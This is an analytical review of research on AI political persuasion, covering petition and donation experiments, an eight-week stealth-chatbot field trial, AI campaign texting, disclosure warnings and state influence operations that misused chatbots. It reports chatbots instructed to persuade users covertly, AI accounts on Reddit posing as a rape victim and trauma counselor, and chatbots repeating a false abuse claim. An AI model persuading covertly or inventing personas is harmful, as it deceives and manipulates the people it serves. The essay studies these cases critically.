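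If the same kinds of people drop out of every group, the comparison between groups stays fair, though it describes only those who stayed. The bias is worse if the conversation itself affects who returns. For instance, people annoyed by the chatbot might refuse another survey, which would leave the AI group unusually receptive. Lin and colleagues found no sign that return rates differed between groups, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that return rates after AI and human conversations did not differ. These results are reassuring, but the kinds of people who returned could still differ between groups.

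Repeated questioning is harder to correct for. Like most researchers in this field, Argyle and colleagues ask the same questions before and after the conversation, so a persuaded participant has already stated a new opinion by the follow-up and may repeat it to be consistent. People in the control group answer the same questions but have no changed answer to stay consistent with.

Survey participants who rate their views right after a chat may remember that rating and repeat it later. Voters outside a survey don't give such a rating, so real shifts may fade faster than these. This bias is more plausible at two weeks than at ten months, when few people will remember their first rating. An experiment could measure it by skipping the immediate question for a random half of the participants.

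### Petitions

Most of this research measures only opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 people in the UK and assigned each of them one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model then tried to persuade the participant to sign, but was instructed not to reveal this aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

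To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. They also measured what people did with money, in slightly different ways in the two experiments.

| Outcome | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 12.8 more people in a hundred | 19.7 more people in a hundred |
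| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor rather than elsewhere | 11.3 more people in a hundred | 6.1 more people in a hundred |
| Donated part of a bonus to the sponsor | 4.9% more of the bonus | Not measured |
| Clicked a screen to raise money (up to 100 clicks) | 2.3 more clicks | Not measured |

The effects in the researchers' own study were comparable to, and often larger than, those in their review of other randomized experiments on petition signing, some of which used face-to-face canvassers. The comparison is rough because the reviewed experiments varied a good deal.

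Some of the effect may also come from a wish to please the researchers, since the control group had chatted about recycling and couldn't guess that the researchers wanted a signature. The control group had also heard little about the petition beyond the survey's questions. An extra group that read a plain leaflet about the cause would show how much of the 19.7 depends on a persuasive chatbot.

### Why opinion is a poor stand-in for action

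The second experiment compared eight strategies. The most effective let the model combine the others freely, and it raised the signing rate by 23.7 percentage points. The next most effective were helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6). Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective, at 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions.

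The effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing, either across these eight strategies (0.18) or across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment (0.05). Where participants said they had learned more, their opinions had moved further, but signatures had not increased.

The lack of a clear correlation is weak evidence. With only eight data points, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. Because the correlation compares strategies rather than individuals, it doesn't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. The result for factual information is more convincing because the researchers assigned the strategies at random and the pattern appeared in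 both experiments.

That result undermines the assumption that behavior follows opinion at a fixed rate. In the first experiment, telling models to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD and signing by 12 percentage points. Instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised support by only 0.07 SD, but signing by 13 points. Applying the first conversion rate to the second result would predict about 4 extra signatures per hundred people, a third of the true number, while applying the second rate to the first result would predict 37, about three times the true number. A risk estimate based only on opinions could therefore be badly wrong in either direction and could also misjudge which strategies are most dangerous.

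A likely explanation, from an exploratory analysis, is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Lin and colleagues saw a similar split in the American election study, where chatbots changed candidate preference mainly among a candidate's opponents but raised the stated likelihood of voting mainly among the candidate's supporters, by 2.4 points for Harris and 2.6 for Trump. A test that measures only changes of opinion would miss people who already agreed and then decided to act.

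### Giving away a pound

The final contest in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders also measured an action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a typed conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a model that discussed something non-political. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

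Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The gap between them was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). AI persuaded 6.0 more people in every hundred to give something, and its donors gave an average of 12.9 pence more.

The stakes were tiny. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so the bonus was worth five minutes of their time, and the researchers had only just given it to them. The petition study allows a limited check on whether this matters, because it varied the bonus from 50 pence to £4. For the £2 and £4 bonuses, the conversation raised donations by 12 pence, or roughly 4% of the average bonus, close to the 4.9% across all bonus sizes. The effect as a share of the bonus therefore did not fall sharply as the bonus grew, although £4 is still a small sum.

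In the same comparison, the effect on donations varied with what the chatbot asked for. Conversations aimed at a signature increased donations by about 5% of the bonus, while a conversation aimed at the donation itself increased them by 21%. However, the charities and instructions also differed.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers, but the charity keeps the first donations. For a one-off action such as a donation or a vote, the effect only has to last until the person acts, and a campaign can start the conversation shortly before then.

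### Votes, repetition and costly choices

Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. More than a month later, people who had heard the case for Harris were still more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had heard the case for Trump, by 3.0 percentage points (0.4 to 5.5). The researchers found no matching effect on intentions to vote for Trump, and they had not planned this analysis in advance. In the study's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that the study did not directly assess real behavior such as turnout. Researchers could check whether participants voted where electoral records are open to them, but the secret ballot prevents them from checking whom participants voted for.

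Hackenburg and colleagues list vote choice and the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions. If a chatbot added 10 points every month and 40% of the accumulated shift survived to the next, the total would level off just under 17 points. If later conversations only restored what people had forgotten, the total would never exceed 10. It could pass 17 if the surviving part faded more slowly with time, as the ten-month figures weakly suggest. No experiment described here can distinguish these cases.

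The closest study is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people discussed true and false information with a chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot kept correcting their misperceptions, perhaps more effectively over time, but they became steadily worse at judging new items without it. However, the experiment tracked a skill rather than how a political opinion builds up.

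These studies also did not test high-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated or make a large recurring donation. In the petition study, the conversation had its weakest effect on the only task that required sustained effort. People could click up to 100 times to raise money for the petition's sponsor, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a single petition, on child poverty.

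## What happens outside the survey

Outside a paid survey, a persuader needs an occasion to argue and someone willing to listen. Both seem to be scarce, though there is much less evidence on this than on persuasion itself. A chatbot that waited for a policy to come up in conversation barely changed opinions in eight weeks, and when campaigns used AI to text voters, only about 1–2% replied.

### An eight-week field experiment

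A field experiment randomizes what happens to people in their ordinary activity rather than in a survey. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports one with 3,160 participants and a design registered in advance. Chance decided which of three groups each participant joined:

1. The stealth group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's initial view of it, without revealing that this was its aim.
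2. The control group had an unmodified chatbot.
3. The overt group had an unmodified chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes/no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifting 1 and 21 people in a hundred, respectively.

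When a chatbot openly argued with participants, the overt group shifted by 21 points, close to the 20.3 points by which chatbots raised support for in-state tuition in Chen and colleagues' 2026 survey. These participants were therefore about as easy to persuade openly as the survey's participants. Unusual stubbornness or fixed views on this policy don't explain the weak stealth result.

Chance could account for the whole stealth effect. With three equal groups of about 1,050 people each, the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 SD, and adjusting for initial opinions would narrow it. The true effect could therefore be zero or three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near the overt effect of 0.36 SD. Fading doesn't fully explain the difference either. If only two fifths of the overt effect survived a month, as in the British follow-up surveys, the remaining 0.14 SD would still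 be four times the stealth effect.

The stealth chatbot's small average effect is harder to explain. The average covers everyone in the group, including people who never mentioned the policy. If one person in ten brought it up, the effect on those people would have been about 0.34 SD, nearly as large as that of the overt conversation, and the same chatbot could have far more influence on a subject that people raise every day. If most of the group brought it up several times, the stealth arguments were weak. That would fit the information-density account, since a chatbot helping with some other request can't insert 25 factual claims about an economic policy without making the persuasion obvious.

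Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into overtly persuasive conversations. This seems right for a campaign or foreign government trying to reach people who aren't interested, but it is less certain for other topics and methods. The experiment covered one economic policy, which may seldom come up when people want help with a recipe or a cover letter, while a war or a presidential candidate might come up often. The chatbot also waited for an opening in the conversation. Another chatbot could raise the subject itself or slant its summaries of the news, and the experiment doesn't show how well either would work.

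### How many voters reply

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used AI systems to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that carry campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI," used one. A Republican strategist told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a person nearly always writes the first text and the AI takes over when someone answers.

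*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) describes an earlier case, in which a group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, hoping to help elect the liberal judge Chris Taylor. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign's report to CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on an August 2026 *Science* feature, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

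| Case | Contacted | Engaged | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin court election | More than 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% | The sponsoring group, to Wisconsin Public Radio |
| Vector Political, a texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% of texts | The firm, to Javaid |
| One midterm campaign | Number not given | Number not given | 1.7% | The campaign, as cited by Tadepalli |
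| People willing to talk politics with an AI | 8,000 people | 73 | About 0.9% | Huxiu |

The rates are surprisingly similar, given that they count different things. Agreeing to discuss politics with an AI is a bigger commitment than answering a text, and the figure of 73 alone doesn't show who the 8,000 were or what invitation they received. The figure supports the other rates but shouldn't be used as an estimate for any particular campaign.

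Firms that sell these systems quote higher numbers. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond, although the firm's own totals come to about one conversation per hundred texts. Both figures could be true if each voter received several texts. At five texts each, the firm would have contacted 500,000 people and received replies from 4% to 6% of them. Subtext, which sells a similar product, advertises its best result, a "peak 4.77% response rate", as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a standard of about 1%.

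A reply also doesn't show that someone changed their mind, since it may be an insult or a request to stop. In the campaign that reported 1.7%, only 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people targeted. The counts had no control group, so they can't show whether the texts changed any votes, even in Wisconsin, where Taylor won by a wide margin.

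Texting itself may be partly to blame for the low rates. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. A voter who already gets five a day may delete another without noticing whether a machine is behind it. The low rates are therefore good evidence about cold texting, but only weak evidence about how willing people are to discuss politics with an AI system they already use.

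### Exposure against persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who worked on the large British experiments, titled a December 2025 paper *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their petition study. If the number of people persuaded is exposure multiplied by persuasiveness, doubling either one doubles the result. Exposure matters more because it varies much more. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, the average effect ranged from 4.7 points for untrained people to about 13 for AI, a factor of less than three. Take-up ranges from around 1% of the people a campaign texts to nearly everyone in a paid survey, a factor of about a hundred. A campaign with a good model would gain little from a slightly better one, but could gain a great deal by getting more people to answer.

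Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Producing the text costs almost nothing, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money goes on getting attention. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a co-author of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, also says that getting people to engage with a chatbot is a high bar.

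But the same reasoning makes Kalla's result less reassuring. Suppose a campaign texts a hundred people, 1.7 of them reply, and every reply turns into a conversation as effective as Kalla's overt one. The campaign would then change about 0.36 minds per hundred people texted. The stealth chatbot changed about 1 per hundred, because everyone in its group was already using it. Though weaker per conversation, the stealth chatbot would be almost three times as effective per person reached, if its small effect is real.

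Few people can use that method, though. A campaign can buy a texting service, but only a chatbot's developer, or someone with influence over the developer, can change how the chatbot talks to all its users. Huxiu likewise argues that if AI becomes the single entry point for search, shopping and political information, even small effects could give a platform a great deal of power.

### Disapproval and warnings

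Voters may also object to the practice itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a campaign contact about an issue they considered highly important. The description randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the respondent would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

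In both countries, people thought contact by AI less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more eager to avoid future campaign contact and trusted the organization responsible less. Openly persuasive contact drew the same five objections, whoever made it. A campaign could therefore win over some of the people who reply while losing the goodwill of others, and persuasion experiments don't measure that loss.

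Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not report a consistent penalty for AI on the sixth question, which was whether people would be willing to take part. People may disapprove of a chatbot and still answer it, or may be about equally unwilling to talk to a human campaigner. The result therefore doesn't establish that voters ignore AI texts because AI sends them. People also only imagined the contact, and the campaign they imagined was open about using AI. A campaign that hid its use of AI would avoid the penalty until someone found out.

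Knowing that a chatbot might have an agenda also makes people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants then argued with GPT-4.1 about housing policy in the first experiment, and with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political topics in the second.

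The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference beyond that. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, which suggests it made them wary of this kind of conversation specifically.

"Roughly half" is less certain than the interval suggests. On the raw 0–100 scale, people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warning reduced that by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two estimates differ because the baseline shift varied widely between topics, and the 48.1% is an average of percentages, which weights the topics differently. The warning clearly helped, but the estimated size of its effect depends on the averaging method.

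A British experiment suggests that the content of a disclosure matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a simple label had only a small effect. When participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and showed its exact instructions, the estimated shift in opinion was at least 2 points smaller on each of the 60 policy issues. The estimates for separate issues agree so closely partly because the estimation method pulls them toward their average.

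Laws on campaign texting mostly concern the simpler kind of disclosure. According to Javaid, campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. If the British result carries over, such a rule would inform voters but do little to reduce persuasion. Outside an experiment, people may also skip a warning or stop noticing it after several conversations.

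### People who ask for themselves

Some people discuss politics with chatbots without being asked to. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots and 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. That is about a fifth of adults, but it includes searches on any topic, not just politics.

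NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions every week. The AI-marketing platform Evertune produced the estimate for Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. Both firms have an interest in persuading campaigns that chatbots matter, so the number needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, the number of political questions people ask chatbots in one week is more than twenty times the number of conversations Vector Political counted in about half a year.

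Even so, 650,000 political questions a week is modest for a country the size of the US. If each came from a different adult, about one American adult in 400 would ask one in a given week. Many of the questions are probably about polling hours or a candidate's record, and one question gives a chatbot much less opportunity to persuade than a 14-minute debate.

People who ask a chatbot a question have already given it their attention, and they may be undecided, or at least open to an answer. McQue reports that chatbots have been recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. A wrong answer about how to vote could make someone lose their vote without changing any opinion, so research on persuasion would miss it.

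Kalla's experiment can't show how much influence such answers have. Its control group used an unmodified chatbot, so any influence an ordinary chatbot has on its users would be present in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. The 0.034 SD is the additional effect of deliberate slanting. Measuring the influence of an ordinary chatbot would require a group that went without chatbots for eight weeks, which would be hard to recruit now that half of adults use them.

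### Do the experimental effects carry over?

Simon's main doubt is whether AI persuasion can get people's attention. On this account, changing a view that someone already holds is even harder. Both obstacles also limit good uses of AI persuasion, such as helping people quit smoking.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI has beaten experts in experiments but places its overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. Linch's estimate differs from the experimental results partly because it includes building relationships, capturing attention and persuading whole populations, while the experiments test a single typed argument. A system could be better than a champion debater at typed argument but still be mediocre at these other skills.

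Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments. Part of that impression is that little AI persuasion seems to be happening. This is reasonable evidence about open campaigning but poor evidence about covert persuasion, because a successful covert effort would leave few signs.

Tadepalli is more categorical and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion," arguing that participants volunteer their attention, and that they probably aren't strongly attached to their opinions and treat the AI as a trusted source. The point about trust is doubtful, since AIhub's account of the election experiments attributes their effects to the messages rather than to belief in AI's authority. The shifts in support for presidential candidates also suggest that people with firm opinions can be persuaded.

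Experiments may understate what current models can do, which is one reply to the doubters. Researchers usually give a model one conversation and a short set of instructions, and consent rules prevent them from testing many kinds of deception. Research also lags behind the technology by months. Linch, who makes this argument despite doubting the larger claims, compares two tests of GPT-4o that draw on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI's contractors rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich had AI accounts post on the forum itself, the accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users.

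The Zurich researchers did this in secret, on a forum with almost 4 million members. Those who replied to the accounts did not know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in research. According to Linch, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the tactics the AI accounts used. The objection to the study is serious whatever it found, because people who come to a forum to have their views challenged have not agreed to let strangers deceive them about sexual violence.

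Linch argues that the deception makes the result more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. That is a fair point about the limits of studying consenting volunteers, but the 98th percentile is still hard to interpret. The researchers compared the AI accounts with ordinary users' records, not with people randomly assigned to answer the same posts. The ranking therefore reflects both persuasive skill and which posts each account answered, how quickly, and how carefully. A high rank among forum users also doesn't show how much anyone's opinion changed or how long the change lasted.

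The rise from the 78th to the 98th percentile isn't good evidence that laboratory tests understate a model's abilities. The first figure is based on contractors' ratings of quality, which are a poor guide to actual persuasion, while the second is based on forum users' reports that they had changed their minds. The invented life stories could also account for much of the difference.

The Reddit study shows that some people will read AI arguments without being paid, at least where they have asked for an argument. Simon's main point still holds, since most voters have not asked for one. The doubters therefore have the better case on unsolicited outreach, where every available count shows low take-up. Their case is weaker for chatbots that people already consult, where the only long experiment covers a single policy.

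Campaigns could resolve part of the dispute themselves. A campaign planning to text a million voters could leave out a random tenth of them, then survey both groups and check public records to see who voted. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of the whole effort, counting people who deleted the message.

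## What the traces of influence operations show

Nobody outside an influence operation can run a randomized test of its effects, because the operators pick their targets and hide their activity. Investigators instead study what the operation leaves behind, such as accounts, posts, websites and the prompts its staff typed into a chatbot. These traces are good evidence of what the operators did and fairly good evidence of how far their material spread, but on their own they provide almost no evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind.

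### How investigators find an operation

Investigators see different traces of an operation depending on where they work. A social media company can count the operation's accounts, posts and views, and see where the operators logged in from. An AI company can read what the operators asked its model to write, but it loses track of the text once they paste it somewhere else. Academics and fact-checkers usually have only what is public.

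OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a fake think tank. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed an address in Israel, listed famous scholars among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

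Several clues pointed to Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, though they hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign of where they came from. They took less care with the articles on their website, which did not come from ChatGPT. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages.

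Someone could plant any one of these clues, so investigators look for several that agree. They also look for accounts that act together. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two operations from China. In one, two sets of suspicious X accounts quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours of each other. All the accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

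Such evidence is usually better at identifying the users' country than their employer. One of the Chinese users called the accounts a "water army", slang for coordinated commenters, and many of the prompts used police vocabulary, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. The people behind the other operation probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, and their prompts don't show who chose the targets.

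### The Breakout Scale

A count of posts doesn't show whether anyone outside the operation noticed them. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* proposes six categories for comparing operations, using evidence that outsiders can check as soon as the material appears. An operation's category depends on how many platforms and communities its material reaches and on who passes it on.

OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from May 2024, found little to worry about. As Tadepalli points out, none of the five operations it covered scored above 2, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The company's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two operations that did much better.

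| Category | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | Chinese comments on technology and tariffs (June 2026) |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | The highest rating in the May 2024 report |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the low end (August 2026) |
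| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | Iran's invented journalists (October 2026) |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian front group in Latin America (October 2026) |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these operations |

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists, who pitched articles about the war between the US and Iran. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The Russians ran a research group called the Social Research Center through an invented director, Mia Clark, and also spread fake recordings. In one, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to shut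 off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

The scale ranks stories by the route they take, not by the size of their audience. The Iranian articles got a 4 because news outlets published them, though they often drew few comments or reactions. One of the Burke Institute's operators made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Twelve channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 subscriptions, including duplicates and fakes. More people may well have read those channels than the Iranian articles, but the operation got only a low 3.

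Johnson takes the 4 and the 5 as signs that the operations had provoked fact-checks and denials. A government's denial is good evidence that a rumor spread far enough to worry officials. But the denial may also have stopped people from believing the rumor, in which case the operation gets a higher rating because its target responded well. The categories are also only ranks, so a 4 isn't twice as influential as a 2 and an average rating has no clear meaning.

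Some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that try to go viral but misses those that work through relationships. It quotes an April 2025 report on a service that ran fake personas for paying clients, in which Anthropic called for ways to evaluate "relationship building and community integration". For example, a fake expert who befriended ten legislators' aides would stay in Category One no matter how much the aides came to rely on the expert's advice.

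### What AI has changed

AI most clearly helps influence operations with language. The Chinese operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters used in Taiwan. One of the Russian operators behind the Burke Institute had ChatGPT write German posts attacking Ukraine and the German government. Clumsy phrasing is a useful clue for investigators, and some still appeared in the Burke Institute operation. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Such mistakes should become rarer as operators leave more of their writing to models.

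Volume has probably grown too. The Chinese operators ordered short comments in bulk, specifying the number. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles as propagandists have adopted generative AI. But output is a poor measure of attention. Most of the posts OpenAI traced to the Chinese operators drew little or no visible engagement.

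The savings from AI are harder to establish, because none of these cases comes with an estimate of what the same work would have cost without it. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT to write reports about wages, hiring and firing, so they still had a payroll. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the Social Research Center's published material seemed to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. AI helped with the fake leaked documents and the paperwork, but it did not replace the staff.

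AI also does not explain why the two October operations reached more people than usual. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach a wider audience than fake social media accounts. Russia had already used a false persona to place articles in real news sites in 2016, and it recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a Category Five rating entirely to AI.

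An influence operation that uses AI should be compared with the same operators working without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attempts such a comparison for hacking by estimating how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth. The company calls this difference "uplift". Its analysts can't watch the same group do the same job without AI, so the estimate depends partly on their judgment.

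### A fake video in the Texas Senate race

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. In it, a man who claimed to be a former student accused Talarico of abuse. The account used the identity of a real person, who told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video (*Fact Check*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had an audience of more than 850,000 on its first day. X then suspended the account.

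Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, and other independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. In MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, supported the connection by noting that accounts that shared the recent material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. This is strong evidence of a common distributor, though a distributor can have more than one client. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the video.

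The audience figure of 850,000 is uncertain. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), from a commentator's newsletter, reported more than 500,000 by the day after the video appeared. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reported more than 1.3 million by November 3. All three figures could be right, since they were counted at different times and some may include copies of the video.

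X can record several views from one person, and automated accounts can add more, so the view counts don't show how many people saw the video. Shalev reports that 15 bots shared it at once. That is far too few to account for most of the views, but their shares could have helped other people find the video. A right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it. Probably few of those followers had been planning to vote for Talarico.

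The total also doesn't show how many viewers could vote in the race. Texas has about 9% of the US population, so if the 850,000 views had been spread evenly across the country, about 77,000 would have come from Texas. Local interest in the race would raise that number, and viewers abroad would lower it. Only X has the data to count the views from Texas.

A week after the video appeared, copies were still online even though the original account had been suspended, and some had hundreds of shares. Like views, shares don't show that people believed the video, since people also share things to mock them or warn others.

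The Breakout Scale doesn't clearly show how far the video spread, either. News organizations covered it and Talarico's campaign responded to it, which might justify a 4 or a 5. But the Associated Press and Lead Stories covered it to expose it as fake, so readers who first saw the accusation in their reports saw the correction at the same time.

### When chatbots repeat the claim

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with its search results, also repeated it, but the pages it cited did not mention the accusation.

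The likely cause is what researchers call a data void, a lack of reliable sources on a claim because it is so new. A chatbot that searches the web at that point finds mostly material from the people spreading the rumor. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, notes that search engines had the same problem with Kremlin propaganda in the previous decade. She also thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without deliberately targeting them.

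Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the claim authority by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first argument is plausible. The second depends on how many people asked the chatbots about the claim, which NewsGuard's test didn't measure and nobody outside the companies knows. Most people who asked had presumably already heard the rumor, so a false answer would have confirmed the story for them rather than introduced it. That could be worse for each person but would affect fewer people.

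Older tests found that chatbots repeated propaganda even when corrections were available. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in June 2024, a third of their responses repeated false Russian narratives, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported that one of the stories was about a supposed wiretap at Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago residence. By August 2026, when NewsGuard and NPR put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to chatbots and search engines, the chatbots did surprisingly well.

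The Talarico failure two months later is compatible with that result. The falsehoods in the August test had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had already had time to answer them. The chatbots were asked about Talarico before anyone had published a correction. Those early hours may matter more in an election, since an operation can release its video just before people vote.

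Neither test measures how often chatbots spread propaganda in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions about known falsehoods, so the failure rate of one third does not apply to chatbot answers in general. Multiplying that rate by the number of people who use chatbots would greatly exaggerate the problem.

### Which operations go uncounted

Every case above was caught. Skilled operators are harder to catch, so published cases may make operations look less effective than they are. But companies also leave out many dull failures, which makes operations look more effective. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the cases in it as its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse.

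For the same reason, the rise in OpenAI's highest rating from 2 in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026 isn't a measured trend. Most operations the company tracks still score 1 or 2. Counting published cases doesn't help much to establish a trend either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists four covert influence operations, and reports from June, August and October add five more. Those nine cases are the ones the company found and decided to publish, so the number of operations under way could have risen or fallen in the meantime.

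Tadepalli calls the operations in OpenAI's reports "hilariously ineffective" but bases this on the ratings from 2024. The description fits most of the published cases, but not the Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI had exposed a month before Tadepalli wrote.

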